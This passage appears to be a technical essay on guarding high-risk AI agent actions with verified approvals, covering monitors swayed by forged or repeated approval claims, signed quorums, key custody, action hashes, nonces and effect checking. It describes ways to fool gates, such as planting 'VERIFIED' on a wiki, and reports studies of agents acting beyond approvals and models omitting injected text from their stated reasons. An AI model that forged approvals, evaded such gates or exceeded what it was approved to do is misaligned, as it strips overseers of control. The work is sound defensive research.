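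Models can also treat repetition as a majority. In a smaller test with two of those models, six copies of the same line overturned 74.7% of correct answers, and six differently named speakers overturned 62.7%. If a deployment agent finds the same false approval on the wiki, in the ticket and in its own memory, all three may come from one edit, but the model may still count them separately. Real discussions between agents have a related weakness. In *Belief in Authority* (2026), agents in ordinary roles agreed more with an agent in an authority role as the conversation went on, although that study used GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, both now old models.

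Giving weight to inserted text is often useful. When the repeated answer was right, Hu and Qu's models corrected 63.1% of their earlier mistakes. An agent that ignored everything its tools returned would be useless, and training probably rewards models for relying on what they read. This reliance makes them vulnerable when outsiders can write some of the text.

These experiments all used questions with known answers. The model gave up answers it could get right on its own, whereas it has no independent information about whether the network team agreed, so it has less basis for rejecting a false claim of approval. On the other hand, a real agent may be able to look up the approval or ask a person before accepting or rejecting the claim. Logs of the model's reasoning may not show that the claim influenced it. When Hu and Qu asked models to justify a changed answer, the models usually gave arguments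 about the question and left out the inserted lines.

### Do the stronger models of 2026 do better?

Hu's monitors were mostly small, and a company would probably use a stronger model as the gate. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.7-Max. They built 350 pairs of histories from customer-service tasks. In one history of each pair, the user states a fact or decision directly. In the other, the same content comes only from a source that lacks the user's authority, such as a third-party report. A later request requires an action that depends on this content. The action is allowed in the first case and prohibited in the second.

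When the memory kept the content but dropped the source, the models took the prohibited action in 50.3% of cases and the permitted one in 49.4%. The memories were word for word the same in both cases, so no model could have told them apart. When the memory did name the source, the models still took the prohibited action 40.5% of the time on average, and GPT-5.5 took it 40.6% of the time. This fits Hu's finding on "requester-reported" that naming a source in prose helps a little.

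A separate label recording what each memory was allowed to authorise worked far better. When the researchers supplied correct labels, prohibited actions fell to 5.8% while permitted ones held at 53.9%. GPT-5.5's rate of prohibited actions fell from 54.3% to 1.4%. So the stronger models could follow a clear statement of authority. GPT-5.4 mini was the exception and still took 33.1% of the prohibited actions.

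Zhan and colleagues then tested one complete pipeline in which a model traced each memory to the message that supported it and software labeled the memory by that message's role (user, assistant or tool). Prohibited actions fell from 59 of 350 to none, with no loss of permitted ones. The design assumes that an attacker can't change the record of who sent each message. The test dealt with facts and preferences in customer service, and none of these studies tested how a frontier model judges a forged quorum.

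Newer models are not reliably better at writing the memories. Of 49 combinations of model and memory-writing instructions, 48 sometimes stored a claim with more authority than its source had. GPT-5.5 did this least often, in 5.2% of cases, largely because it seldom stored the claims at all.

### Telling the model to distrust unverified claims

The easiest fix is to add a sentence to the prompt. Hu told six of the open monitors that an action counts as authorised only if someone has verified the authorisation, and that they must refuse or escalate any action whose authorisation is only claimed or reported, no matter who claims it.

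The instruction's results varied widely across models. The status-loss effect disappeared on Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-7B, and Qwen2.5-14B still approved 99% of safe requests marked as verified. The effect grew on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Llama-3.1-8B approved only 2% of safe requests marked as verified, which would block nearly all of a company's legitimate changes. A team that tested the instruction on Qwen2.5-14B and then switched models could end up with either failure.

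General warnings do worse. When Zhan and colleagues told their seven models that memory might be distorted or unreliable, prohibited actions fell from 50.3% to 26.2%, but permitted ones fell almost identically, from 49.4% to 26.1%. The warning made the models more hesitant without helping them distinguish prohibited actions from permitted ones.

Instructing the component that writes the notes is more promising, because it still sees the source. When Zhan and colleagues forced the memory writers to keep the claim being studied, the writers overstated its authority in 55.8% of cases. Adding an instruction to preserve who made the claim and whether anyone had endorsed it cut that to 9.9%. Cerruti and colleagues had mixed results with a similar instruction, which told writers to record only permissions that an authorised approver had granted. The share of unauthorised requests that executors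 carried out fell from 45.9% to 11.8% in finance and from 26.6% to 8.5% in procurement, but rose from 10.5% to 20.4% in cybersecurity. There, for reasons the researchers don't know, the instruction made the writers produce more malformed updates. The memory system rejected these updates, so old permissions stayed in force.

Hu concludes that a workflow should carry a claim's verification status as structured data tied to the claim, and that the monitor should read it directly. That seems right, though Hu didn't build or test such a system. A data field offers little protection if a language model can rewrite it. In one of Hu's smaller experiments, which passed the status through a summariser in a labelled data field, Qwen2.5-7B preserved it more than 85% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B only 10%, although Llama had preserved the same status in plain prose every time.

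A model that follows Hu's instruction perfectly can still be fooled by a forgery. The instruction makes approval depend on whether the note describes the authorisation as verified, and nobody in the experiment was trying to cheat. An attacker who guesses the rule can add the word "VERIFIED" to the false approval on the wiki page, and a monitor that follows the instruction will then open the port.

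## Signed approvals and the counting of a quorum

A signed approval contains a value calculated from the approval's text and a secret key. Anyone can type the word "VERIFIED", but only someone with the key can produce that value. Code at the gate can check the value regardless of which ticket, page or agent carried the record.

### Shared secrets and signing keys

The simpler kind of signed approval uses an HMAC (hash-based message authentication code). The network lead's approval tool and the gate hold the same secret. The tool runs the approval text and the secret through a hash function, which turns any input into a short string of fixed length. It attaches that string to the text, and the gate repeats the calculation and checks that the two strings match. Changing "test environment" to "live system" in the text changes the string completely, and someone without the secret can't work out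 the new one.

Checking a code requires the same secret as making one. If all three approvers share one secret with the gate, the network lead can produce an approval in the security lead's name. Giving each approver a different secret prevents that, but the gate still holds all three, so anyone who breaks into it can forge a full quorum. Every other component that checks approvals, such as a second gate or an audit service, needs the secrets too.

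With public-key signatures, each approver has a private key that makes signatures and a matching public key that can only check them. The gate stores only public keys, so an attacker who copies everything it stores still can't sign as the security lead. An attacker who controls the gate may still be able to make it skip the check, but can't forge a signature that would convince an auditor.

*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a format for approval records and forbids the use of shared secrets at any step of checking a record offline. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) reports that the HMAC receipts in Kodathala's earlier system, which relied on a shared secret, proved nothing to a third party. In the newer design, the approver signs with a passkey, a private key held on the approver's phone.

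An HMAC is still reasonable in a small system where one program is both gate and executor and nobody else needs to check the records. That program can already open the port, so an attacker who controls it gains little from also being able to forge an approval.

Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, tested public-key approvals for restarting an agent that has halted. A person signs a record containing the system's evidence about the halt and the person's decision. Fernandez made 200 such records and attacked each in nine ways, such as altering a field, swapping the signer's name or signing with an unknown key. The verifier detected all 1,800 attacks. This mainly shows that the software works as designed, since the guarantee comes from Ed25519, the established signature method it uses.

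### Verification belongs in code

A model that reads "signature valid" in its context has not verified the signature. Checking an Ed25519 signature requires exact arithmetic on numbers more than 70 digits long. A model could run a verification program as a tool, but then the program would do the checking, so the gate may as well use its result directly.

In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared what models requested with what a tool carried out in simulated tasks such as paying an expense claim. Each model read a statement that someone had approved the payment and a description of the supporting proof. It could request the payment, take a safe step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing. Code at the payment tool checked the proof itself. When the proof was invalid, Llama 4 Maverick still requested the action in 54.2% of trials and Nemotron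 3 Super in 52.1%, compared with 0.8% for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude Sonnet 5. The tool carried out none of these requests because its code is designed to reject every invalid proof. This protection holds only if every request has to go through the tool.

The two careful models weren't checking signatures either. Zhu and colleagues altered the proofs in ten ways, and only the reuse of an out-of-date proof clearly reduced requests in at least three of the four models. A model can notice an old date by reading it, but finding a fault in a signature requires code. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 requested the action 33 to 42 percentage points more often when a claim of delegated authority was authenticated than when it was unsigned. The model had no way of knowing whether the claim was true, and the increase was similar for true and false claims.

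A gate that blocks bad requests can't make a model submit good ones. In one of the experiments, under a two-of-three rule, Claude acted on only 0.8% of the true claims. A firewall change with two real approvals could wait indefinitely if the model were that cautious. A workflow can avoid this by having code resume the saved call once the quorum exists, as in the *Agent-First Tool API* design, instead of asking the model to decide again.

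### The quorum rule

For an action *a*, let S(*a*) be the set of people who have signed it and are entitled to:

- S(*a*) = {*p* : *p* is an eligible approver for *a*, and a valid signature on *a* exists under *p*'s own key}
- *a* has a quorum if and only if |S(*a*)| ≥ k

Here |S(*a*)| is the number of people in the set. For the firewall change, three people are eligible and k is 2. Because S(*a*) contains people rather than records, a second signature from the same person does not increase the count.

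Zhu and colleagues use a more general version. Their rule lists the groups whose joint signatures are enough, and the gate checks whether the signers include at least one complete group. The two-of-three rule becomes a list of three pairs: security and network, security and owner, network and owner. Deleting the last pair makes security's signature mandatory, which a simple count can't express.

The authority cut is the smallest number of approvers an attacker must compromise to get a valid proof for a false claim, provided that the approvers control their keys independently and the honest ones don't sign false claims. For the firewall change, it is two. In a check with one model, Llama, no false claim led to an action when the attacker had fewer signers than the cut, and every false claim did when the attacker had enough.

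As a procedure, the rule looks like this:

1. Load the rule for this kind of action (k and the eligible roles) and the approver directory, which lists each approver's public key and role. Both must come from a source that neither the agent nor the approval records can change.
2. For each approval record, find the signer's key in the directory and use it to check the signature.
3. Check that the signer has a role that the rule accepts.
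4. Discard any record from a person or key that the gate has already counted.
5. Count the people who remain and compare the number with k.
6. Refuse if the number is too low or if anything went wrong along the way, such as an unreadable record, an unknown key or a directory that didn't respond.

The signed text must also identify the exact action, expire, and work only once, or last month's approval would still pass.

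Suppose the company's directory has keys for Amara, the security lead; Ben, the network lead; Carla, who owns the billing service; and Dev, a junior network engineer. Only the first three may approve firewall changes.

| What the gate receives | What it finds | Eligible people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A line from the wiki: "two of three approvers agreed" | No signatures | 0 | Refuse |
| Two approvals from Ben, one from his phone and one from his laptop | Two valid signatures, one person | 1 | Refuse |
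| Approvals in Ben's and Carla's names, signed with one key that someone enrolled twice | Two names, one key | 1 | Refuse |
| Approvals from Amara and Dev | Two valid signatures, but Dev's role is not eligible | 1 | Refuse |
| Approvals from Amara and Carla | Two valid signatures from two eligible people | 2 | Quorum exists |

The invented tally fails because it contains no signed approvals to count. Dev's approval is harder to catch because he did sign it. A gate that only verified signatures would have opened the port.

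Designs differ on how to handle a bad record that arrives with good ones. If Dev adds his signature to Amara's and Carla's, the procedure above refuses the change even though a quorum exists. Fernandez requires at least k valid signatures from different people, so an extra invalid one doesn't matter. Ignoring bad records is safe against forgery as long as the gate counts only good ones. Refusing the change makes an attempted forgery more noticeable, but lets anyone who can attach a record block a legitimate change. In either design, the gate should refuse the change if it can't read the rule or the directory, because it can't determine which records are good.

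### Who controls the directory

The count is only as reliable as the list of keys behind it. If an approval file supplied its own list, a forger could generate two new keys, label them "security" and "network", and sign with both, and every signature would verify. The forger could also set k to 1 in the same file. Schrock therefore requires the checking side to select the approvers, and treats a set chosen by whoever presents the records as insufficient even when every signature is valid.

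An outside supplier that runs the directory can't forge Amara's signature, but it can enrol its own key under her name, which Schrock calls "relocating the forgery rather than preventing it". The draft tells organisations to sign the directory with a key they control. If a supplier runs the directory, an administrator or a quorum of existing approvers must also sign each new entry. The draft tells verifiers to give less weight to a directory that only the supplier has signed, although Schrock acknowledges that the reference software doesn't do this yet.

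Fernandez makes the registry of approvers read-only for the running system and requires a signed approval for any change to it. Without some rule like this, a deployment agent that could add keys to the directory could open the port with only one real approver by adding one key, or with none by adding two.

When someone loses approval rights, Fernandez's verifier still accepts the approvals they signed beforehand but flags them, and it rejects any they sign later. This suits an audit of past decisions better than a check made just before a port is opened.

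A directory connects a key to a name, and the gate accepts that connection without checking it. If Ben managed to enrol as two employees with two keys, the gate would count him twice. Preventing that depends on how carefully the company checks identity when it enrols people.

### EP-QUORUM

*Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026) specifies this kind of procedure in detail. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical internet standards. Version 04 is dated 6 September 2026.

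Its rule has ten checks, two of which apply only when approvers must sign in a set order. The policy must be readable, and every signature must be valid and cover the same action. Every signer must be on the list in the stated role. The signers must be different people with different keys, and none may be the party that requested the action. There must be at least k signers, and by default their approvals must be timestamped within 15 minutes of the first. If any check fails, or the software doesn't recognise a condition, no quorum exists.

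EP-QUORUM rejects the whole quorum if even one signature is invalid. To prevent one bad approval from invalidating the rest, the service collecting approvals checks each one as it arrives and keeps bad ones out. The executor then repeats the full check before acting, rather than relying on the service's checks.

Schrock describes passing all ten checks as "approval evidence, not a complete authorization decision". Before the action may run, the organisation still has to apply its current policy and make sure that nobody has already used the approval. Besides "satisfied" and "refuse", the base receipt draft allows a third result, "indeterminate", for example when the verifier can't reach the information it needs about revoked keys. A cautious gate should treat that result as a refusal.

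The draft is a useful checklist, but it isn't a standard. It is an individual submission that no IETF group is listed as having adopted, and it expires in March 2027 unless someone renews it. Schrock's company, EMILIA Protocol, Inc., develops the receipt format that EP-QUORUM relies on, so the company has an interest in other organisations adopting the draft. Most of the tests come from the same source. Three verifiers written in different programming languages give the same results on the published test cases, but they share one repository, and Schrock describes their agreement as a consistency check rather than independent evidence. A separately written verifier for the base format passed 164 test cases in July 2026, before the current version.

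The specification is also still changing. In version 03, from July, Schrock claimed that the signatures could prove the order in which approvers signed. Each signed record contained a hash of the information the previous approver was due to sign. But that information existed before anyone had signed it, so approvers could sign in reverse order and still pass verification. Version 04 withdraws the claim and includes the previous approver's signature in the hash. Schrock doesn't claim to have formally proved the new method. The flaw wouldn't have affected the firewall rule, which doesn't depend on order, but a company that wanted the network team to sign only after security would have relied on a false guarantee.

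### One joint signature or several separate ones

In a threshold signature scheme, several people hold shares of one signing key, and enough of them together can produce one joint signature, so two approvals can result in a single signature. *Crossroads* (2026) gives a formal definition in which key generation produces one public key and N secret shares. Each signer uses a share to make a partial signature, and any t partial signatures combine into a joint signature that verifies under the public key. For the firewall change, N would be 3 and t would be 2. In the *Crossroads* design, the holders generate the key together, so no central party has to create it and hand out the shares.

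A threshold signature scheme makes the gate simpler, because the gate stores only one public key and checks only one signature. An approver also can't reach the threshold by using the same share twice.

However, the joint signature normally doesn't show which two people signed, so an auditor who wants to know whether security approved the port needs another record. Because all shares count equally, a single key split this way also can't enforce a rule that security must be one of the two signers. Separate signatures give the gate more to store and check, but each one identifies its signer.

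The people who hold the shares may not be the approvers. *ChainIT Transaction Truth* (2026), a paper on payment systems, gives the example of a company that requires two officers to approve a transfer while a separate group of infrastructure signers holds the shares of the wallet's key. The officers may have no shares, and the signers may have no authority to approve payments, so a valid transfer needs both the officers' approval and enough of the signers' shares. Schrock similarly argues that combining enough shares of a secret shows only that someone had enough shares, unless each holder also approves the action separately.

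Separate signatures therefore seem the better default for approval records. A threshold scheme is more useful for protecting the executor's signing key, because an attacker who breaks into one machine gets only one share of the key.

### Votes counted on a server

Some products count a quorum through ordinary logins. ShoreGuard's *Approval Workflows (Quorum)* describes a quorum for approving changes to a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. An administrator lists the eligible voters and sets the number of votes required. Voters then send their approvals to the server, which counts them.

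The server records votes without acting on them until the count reaches the required number, and then it passes the approval on exactly once. It rejects votes from people who aren't on the list and second votes from the same person. One vote against a proposal ends it immediately, however many people have approved it. If the firewall change used this system, the server would reject Dev's vote and Ben's second vote, and the tally on the wiki would not affect the count.

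The emergency path is a command called "approve-all", which only administrators can use while a quorum rule is active. Companies need something like it, because two of the three approvers might be unreachable during an outage. But the quorum then doesn't restrict administrators, and an attacker who takes over one administrator's account doesn't need any approvers. The guide lists notifications for votes, completed quorums and delays, but none for the use of "approve-all". A company using such a command should probably add its own alert and make sure that no agent has administrator access.

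Automated submissions can also weaken a quorum. ShoreGuard counts an attempt to apply a new policy as a vote for it, so that an automated deployment pipeline can take part in the quorum. If two votes are required, only one person then has to approve the policy. A deployment agent that can start the pipeline therefore supplies one of the two votes for its own change. Dynamic's *Quorum policies* describes a planned digital-wallet feature that prevents this by not letting members approve their own proposals. The feature also requires each approver to sign.

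Having a server count unsigned approvals can be enough if approvers log in themselves, the agent can't write to the vote store, and the same server controls the action. But without signatures, anyone who can edit the server's database can add votes, and an auditor has to trust the server's records. Signatures are more valuable when an approval passes through systems that the gate doesn't control, including the agent.

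### Keeping signing keys away from the agent

The checks so far work only if nobody else can sign as Amara. If the deployment agent can read the files containing Amara's and Ben's private keys, it can forge a quorum that passes every check.

Kodathala and colleagues argue that an approval protects an action only if someone who has taken over the agent still can't produce it. This depends more on where the approval key is kept than on what type of key it is. An attacker who takes over the agent may be able to use a passkey kept on the same computer, even though passkeys usually count as strong protection because they depend on a device the user has.

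Schrock sorts keys by who holds them. He recommends a key that stays on the approver's own device and requires a fingerprint, face scan or PIN for each signature. A key stored in software on the approver's computer gives less assurance. In the weakest arrangement, a service logs the approver in and signs on their behalf. Schrock advises treating that signature as the service's claim about what happened. A chat tool that signs with its own key whenever someone presses "approve" would fall into this group.

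An agent that acts as an approver can't provide a fingerprint, so another component has to hold its key. *Approval Laundering* (2026) discusses *KITA*, a design for high-stakes approvals that uses threshold signatures and keeps the key shares out of the language model's process. In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026), an agent has to request each signature through several layers of checks. Dedicated hardware makes a key hard to copy, but an agent that can get the hardware to sign anything can misuse the key without copying it.

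How much those checks can do depends on what the operator knew beforehand. If the operator has already approved an exact software patch, the system can compare the agent's request with it. If the agent writes the patch itself, there is no approved version to compare it with, so the request goes through a separate set of checks.

The gate should also distinguish a human's approval from an agent's. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) gives the agent its own credential and uses two markers, one for an agent acting within limits set by a person and one for a person's approval of a specific action. The second marker comes with the person's passkey signature, which the agent's credential can't produce.

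Protecting the approvers' keys doesn't help if the agent can carry out the action without them. *Guarded Commits* (2026) describes how this happens with code changes. When a person approved and merged a change on GitHub, the same login typically covered both steps. Now an agent may hold the merge credential while a person reviews the change elsewhere, so the merge can go ahead without the review. For the same reason, the deployment agent should never hold the firewall password.

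## Tying an approval to the action that is carried out

Keeping the firewall password away from the agent forces every change through the gate, but the gate may still accept a real approval that was given for a different change. If Amara and Carla sign a record that reads "approved" and names only the ticket, an agent could attach their signatures to a request for another port, and the gate would count them as a quorum.

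European payment rules address the same problem with a requirement called dynamic linking. As Kodathala and colleagues explain, the code that confirms a remote payment must depend on the amount and the payee, the customer must see both, and changing either must invalidate the code. An agent's action usually has more details than a payment, and an approval has to cover every detail that affects the outcome.

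### A hash of the exact action

The usual method is to have the approvers sign a hash of the proposed action. However, software can write the same action in several ways. It might put the port before the source address or after it, and an extra space changes a hash as completely as a different port does. The gate therefore rewrites each proposal in a fixed format, called a canonical form, before hashing it:

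- *h* = SHA-256(canonical form of the action)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function. Kodathala and colleagues use RFC 8785, a specification that fixes the order of fields, the spacing and the way numbers are written in JSON, a common data format. Their gateway also standardises some values, for example by putting email addresses in lower case, and rejects any argument that the tool's definition doesn't list.

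Small differences in format can break the check. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which the researchers rated the strongest outside design they tested, writes decimal numbers in its own way, so a checker written in another programming language would compute a different hash for three of five sample numbers. That error is safe because it only blocks honest requests. It is more dangerous for two different actions to produce the same text before hashing. If a program ran the fields together, port 844 with priority 31 and port 8443 with priority 1 would both become "84431". Labelling each field prevents this.

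For the firewall change, the check works like this:

1. The deployment agent proposes to open port 8443 to the partner's address. The gate saves the proposal in canonical form and computes its hash, which begins, say, 7c1e.
2. Amara and Carla review the details and each sign a record containing that hash.
3. The agent then submits the change with both approvals, but the port is now 9443.
4. The gate puts this request in canonical form and hashes it. The new hash begins b04d.
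5. The hashes differ, so the gate refuses. Both signatures are still valid, but for port 8443.

The gate refuses any edit to the approved action, whether or not port 9443 is riskier. Even after a harmless edit, such as limiting the rule to fewer addresses, the agent would have to ask for approval again.

Kodathala and colleagues make the substitution even harder by having the gateway run its own saved copy of the proposal. The agent only needs to send the approval's identifier. If it also sends arguments and their hash differs from the approved one, the gateway runs nothing. In their scripted tests, changing the action after approval succeeded every time when the approval covered a whole session and never when it covered a specific action. They expected this result because a hash comparison is deterministic.

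Existing software often lacks this check. The same researchers audited ten agent runtimes, which are frameworks for building agents, and could measure binding in eight approval mechanisms. Three kept the approved action fixed, one did so partially, and four allowed a different action to run after approval. The audit covered each mechanism's documented behaviour, so a careful development team could have closed some of these gaps itself.

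### What else the approval has to fix

The hash stops the agent from changing the port, but a genuine approval for the right port can still be misused. Each field below prevents a different misuse.

| Field in the signed record | Misuse that succeeds without it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the action | The agent changes the port after approval |
| Agent | A helper agent uses an approval meant for the deployment agent |
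| Session | The same agent uses the approval later, in an unrelated task |
| Policy version | An approval given under old rules counts after the company tightens them |
| Hash of the evidence | Someone reuses the approval after the test results behind it have changed |
| Expiry time | An unused approval from last month opens the port today |
| Nonce | An approval that already opened the port opens it again after the company closes it |

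It is easy to omit a field that an approval token needs. Yang Wang's working draft *Approval Laundering* proposes such a token, but Wang's first design left out the agent and session. A helper agent could then have reused the main agent's approval, because the token would have been identical for both. Wang added both fields and kept the expiry time. The session identifier is needed because an expiry time only limits how long an approval lasts and wouldn't prevent its use in another conversation five minutes later.

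*Guarded Commits* records the policy version in force when a workflow transaction begins and uses it for every later check in that transaction. This prevents a mixture of old and new rules, but a firewall change begun on Monday morning could finish under rules that the company replaced at noon. A gate that must apply the newest rules has to compare the recorded version with the current one just before acting.

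The facts behind an approval can change even if the rules don't. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, give the example of an agent approved to mark invoice 4711 as paid. The company then blocklists the vendor. The invoice, the agent and the requested update are unchanged, and the approval may not expire for hours. Their system, EffectMatch, ties each approval to a numbered version of the task's state, so blocklisting the vendor invalidates the old approval.

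Evidence needs its own hash because approvers often rely on material that isn't part of the action. Carla may agree to open the port after reading a scan that found no flaws in the billing service. If a second scan finds a flaw, the hash of the firewall rule stays the same. A hash of the evidence lets the gate detect that the current scan is not the one she read. *Guarded Commits* applies this idea to code review, where the system can reuse an earlier approval only if the code change and the test results both match. The system also stores the version of the software that displayed the evidence, so that an auditor can reconstruct what the approver saw on screen.

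That record can't include anything the reviewer saw elsewhere, such as a colleague's chat message. It also depends on the display being accurate. In July 2026, *GhostApproval*, a disclosure by the security company Wiz, reported that approval prompts in several of six AI coding assistants did not show the real target of an edit. Some vendors treated this as a flaw and fixed it, but Anthropic disputed the finding.

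### Using an approval only once

A nonce works only if the gate keeps a reliable list of the nonces it has accepted. The gate has to check the list and add the new nonce in one indivisible step, or two copies of a request arriving together could both pass. It should do this before the action starts. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a gate that puts the action in canonical form, checks that someone authorised that exact effect, and uses up a one-time permission in a ledger before anything runs.

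Zhang and colleagues also have the system use up the approval before it runs the action. If the system crashes after that, it treats the approval as used, even if the action never ran. They accept that someone then has to approve the action again, which is a nuisance during an outage but better than paying an invoice twice.

The list of used nonces should also be kept in storage that restoring a workflow doesn't rewind. In five of the mechanisms that Kodathala and colleagues audited, an approved action ran a second time after they restored the workflow to an earlier saved state. The software had recorded the approval's use in the workflow's state, so restoring the earlier state erased the record, and the approval had no nonce or expiry time of its own.

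With a quorum, approvals of separate proposals can also be wrongly combined. Suppose the deployment agent proposes the port change on Monday, and only Amara approves it. The agent makes an identical proposal on Thursday, and only Carla approves it. Neither proposal has two approvals, but both have the same action hash, so a gate that matches signatures only by that hash could combine Monday's signature with Thursday's. To prevent this, each proposal should have its own nonce, which every approver signs. The gate should count only signatures with the same nonce toward a quorum, and mark all of the quorum's signatures as used in a single step.

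Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that checks security proofs, to confirm that these protections are separate. When they removed the step that uses up an approval, only the single-use guarantee failed. When approvals covered a session instead of an action, single use still held, but both guarantees that tie an approval to an action failed.

Approvers may not want to sign every routine change, so some systems offer reusable approvals. The same researchers' gateway lets an approver tick "allow similar", which makes the approval reusable up to a maximum number of times. A few details can vary within limits, such as an amount up to a cap, but the recipient and account cannot change. The researchers tested this option with simulated approvers against attempts to redirect an approval to a new recipient. It reduced the success rate of these attempts from 20% to zero when the approver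 usually noticed changes, but raised it from 30% to 70% when the approver often clicked without reading, because one careless click then covered several later actions. For something as risky as a firewall change, approving each action separately seems the better default.

### Making the final step check the record

These fields help only if the component that carries out the action checks them. Many systems keep approvals in a separate interface or a log, and an entry reading "Alice approved" does not identify which action, policy or evidence she approved. *Guarded Commits* instead makes the approval part of the workflow transaction, the tracked series of steps that leads to one irreversible action.

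At the start, a component called the transaction manager gives the transaction an identifier and fixes the policy version. It also fixes a position in the approval ledger, a list that the system can add to but not edit. Another component checks the workflow's plan to make sure that every route to the action passes through a suitable approval step. The approver's decision then goes into the ledger with the evidence. Finally, an adapter that alone holds the credential for the action checks four conditions:

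- The steps that the workflow took include the approval required on that route.
- The approver decided under the policy version and ledger position fixed at the start.
- The item about to be used has the same hash as the item approved.
- If the decision reuses an earlier approval or comes from an automatic rule, that reuse or rule is valid.

If any condition fails, the adapter doesn't act. It accepts each decision only once per transaction.

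The route condition prevents a problem that a hash can't. A firewall workflow might have an ordinary branch that needs approval from the security and network teams and an emergency branch that needs only the duty manager's. If the workflow took the ordinary branch, the adapter would reject an approval from the duty manager alone, even if it was genuine and referred to the exact change. The language model doesn't determine which route the record shows, because the surrounding software reports the steps or reconstructs them from signed events.

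Approvers can also edit a proposal. If Ben narrows the source address before agreeing, the record contains hashes of the original proposal, his edit and the result. The adapter carries out only the result. In a quorum, Amara would have to approve again if she had signed the original.

Reusing an earlier approval creates a new ledger record that points to the original decision. A reused approval can't be the source for another, so every copy leads back to a person or to an automatic rule that the policy allows. This prevents the drift that Cerruti and colleagues found in agent memory, where later records turned into permissions that nobody had given.

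The evidence for the design comes from synthetic plans and records of past work, not from live deployment. The researchers wrote 999 synthetic workflow plans, some with a missing or unsuitable approval step, and the plan checker classified all of them correctly. They also reconstructed approval records from 271,035 public examples of code review, translation and writing assistance. The hashes matched in all 252,386 cases that had a stored item to compare. This shows that the record format can be rebuilt from past data, but it does not show how well the adapter would resist an attack, because none of the examples contained real proof of the reviewers' credentials.

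The same data suggests caution about reusing decisions. In code review, exact matching would have avoided only 0.9% of reviews. In writing assistance it would have avoided 72%, but about 38% of those reused decisions differed from what the person actually decided. People can decide differently even when the recorded context is identical, so an old approval is weak evidence that someone would agree again.

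*Guarded Commits* allows for one decision-maker per approval step and lists quorums as an open problem. Its conditions could cover several approvers, but the system would also need rules for conflicts of interest and disagreements among approvers. A company could probably partly fill this gap by storing all the signed approvals as one ledger record and having the adapter count them.

### When the record matches and the effect doesn't

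*Approval Laundering*, dated 22 September 2026, tested how often an agent's actions go beyond an approval when no attacker is involved. Wang gave Anthropic's Claude Code ordinary tasks in specially prepared environments, with 19 or 20 usable runs for each kind of failure. A run counted as a failure if something happened that the approval did not cover and Claude Code did not ask for approval again.

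The proposed defence, Approval Token, is an authentication code over seven fields: the person who approved, the agent, the session, the tool, a hash of the arguments, the scope of the approval and an expiry time. Wang evaluated it mainly by applying the token's check to the recorded runs and counting the failures that would remain.

| Failure class | How the action departed from the approval | Failures without the token | Failures with the token |
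|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | A helper agent used the main agent's approval | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Temporal | A later session used an earlier approval | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Scope | An approved command reached data beyond what the approval described | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Argument | An approved command had effects that its text did not mention | 9 of 20 (45%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Tool (different tool) | The agent tried to get the result through an unapproved tool | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
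| Tool (same command name) | The approved name led to a different program | 20 of 20 | Not tested |
| Semantic | The description for the approver left out what the command touched | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The token removed the delegation and temporal failures because it did not match when a recorded identifier was different. A helper agent has a different identifier from the main agent, and a later session has a different identifier from an earlier one. The token also blocked every attempt in six further live runs, three of each kind. But the agent didn't finish its task in any of them, and the study did not test whether the token would allow a legitimate handover.

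In the scope failures and eight of the nine argument failures, every recorded field matched. The agent ran the approved command in the right session, but the command caused other software to do something more. The token only compares recorded fields, so it did not block these runs. In the ninth argument failure, the agent had added a second command to the approved one. The token requires an exact match for that kind of approval, so it blocked this run. That one run accounts for the whole drop from 45% to 40%, and a change of one run in 20 is not statistically significant.

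The firewall change could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the approved rule allows traffic from a named list, "partner addresses", and a colleague later adds a whole office network to that list. The rule's text and hash are unchanged, but the port is now open to many more machines. Here the company can prevent this by replacing the list's name with the actual addresses before hashing. But if applying the rule also triggers a script that copies it to a second firewall, approvers can't learn that from the original call, however detailed it is.

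The failure rates do not measure how often this happens in practice. Wang designed the environments to allow these failures, used one product with one model, and defined what each approval covered without asking users. The study counts it as a failure when a permission lasts into the next session, but some people who click "always allow" presumably want that. The temporal test used an invented identifier for the earlier session, because Claude Code doesn't record one for its lasting permissions. The runs were not fully independent, because each began with a summary of an earlier session. With 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the 45% rate is 26% to 66%.

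The token also has no nonce, and the check Wang describes does not invalidate a token after use, so the same agent could presumably repeat an approved call until the token expires. The prototype stored its secret key in a file that the agent's user account could read. The draft has not been peer reviewed. Its explanation of why the token failed is more reliable than its percentages, because the explanation follows from what the token check compares.

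### Checking what actually changed

If an approved call can have unapproved effects, the remaining option is to check the effects. Wang suggests examining the surrounding scripts before anyone approves the command, but did not test this. Checking only whether the environment had changed since the approval would not have helped in that study, because whatever caused the extra effects was already there when the command was approved.

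Zhang and colleagues check the result. Before the action runs, the application lists the changes that it may leave behind. Call this list *A*. EffectMatch then carries out the action provisionally, collects the changes that actually occurred (*E*), and classifies the result:

- exact = *E* is complete and *E* = *A*
- diverged = *E* is complete and *E* ≠ *A*
- indeterminate = EffectMatch can't establish that *E* is complete

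For invoice 4711, *A* contains one change, from "pending" to "paid". If the database also creates a notification automatically, *E* contains two changes. The update reports success, but EffectMatch cancels both changes and stops any later steps that depend on them. The agent can't write *A* or report *E*, because it would then be checking its own work.

In tests on three database tasks, a system that checks only the command blocked all nine unapproved changes visible in the command's text. It blocked none of the 27 runs in which an unchanged command produced the wrong result, while EffectMatch blocked all 27. On 12 business tasks for which the researchers worked out the approved result in advance, EffectMatch accepted all 36 correct runs and rejected all 117 incorrect ones.

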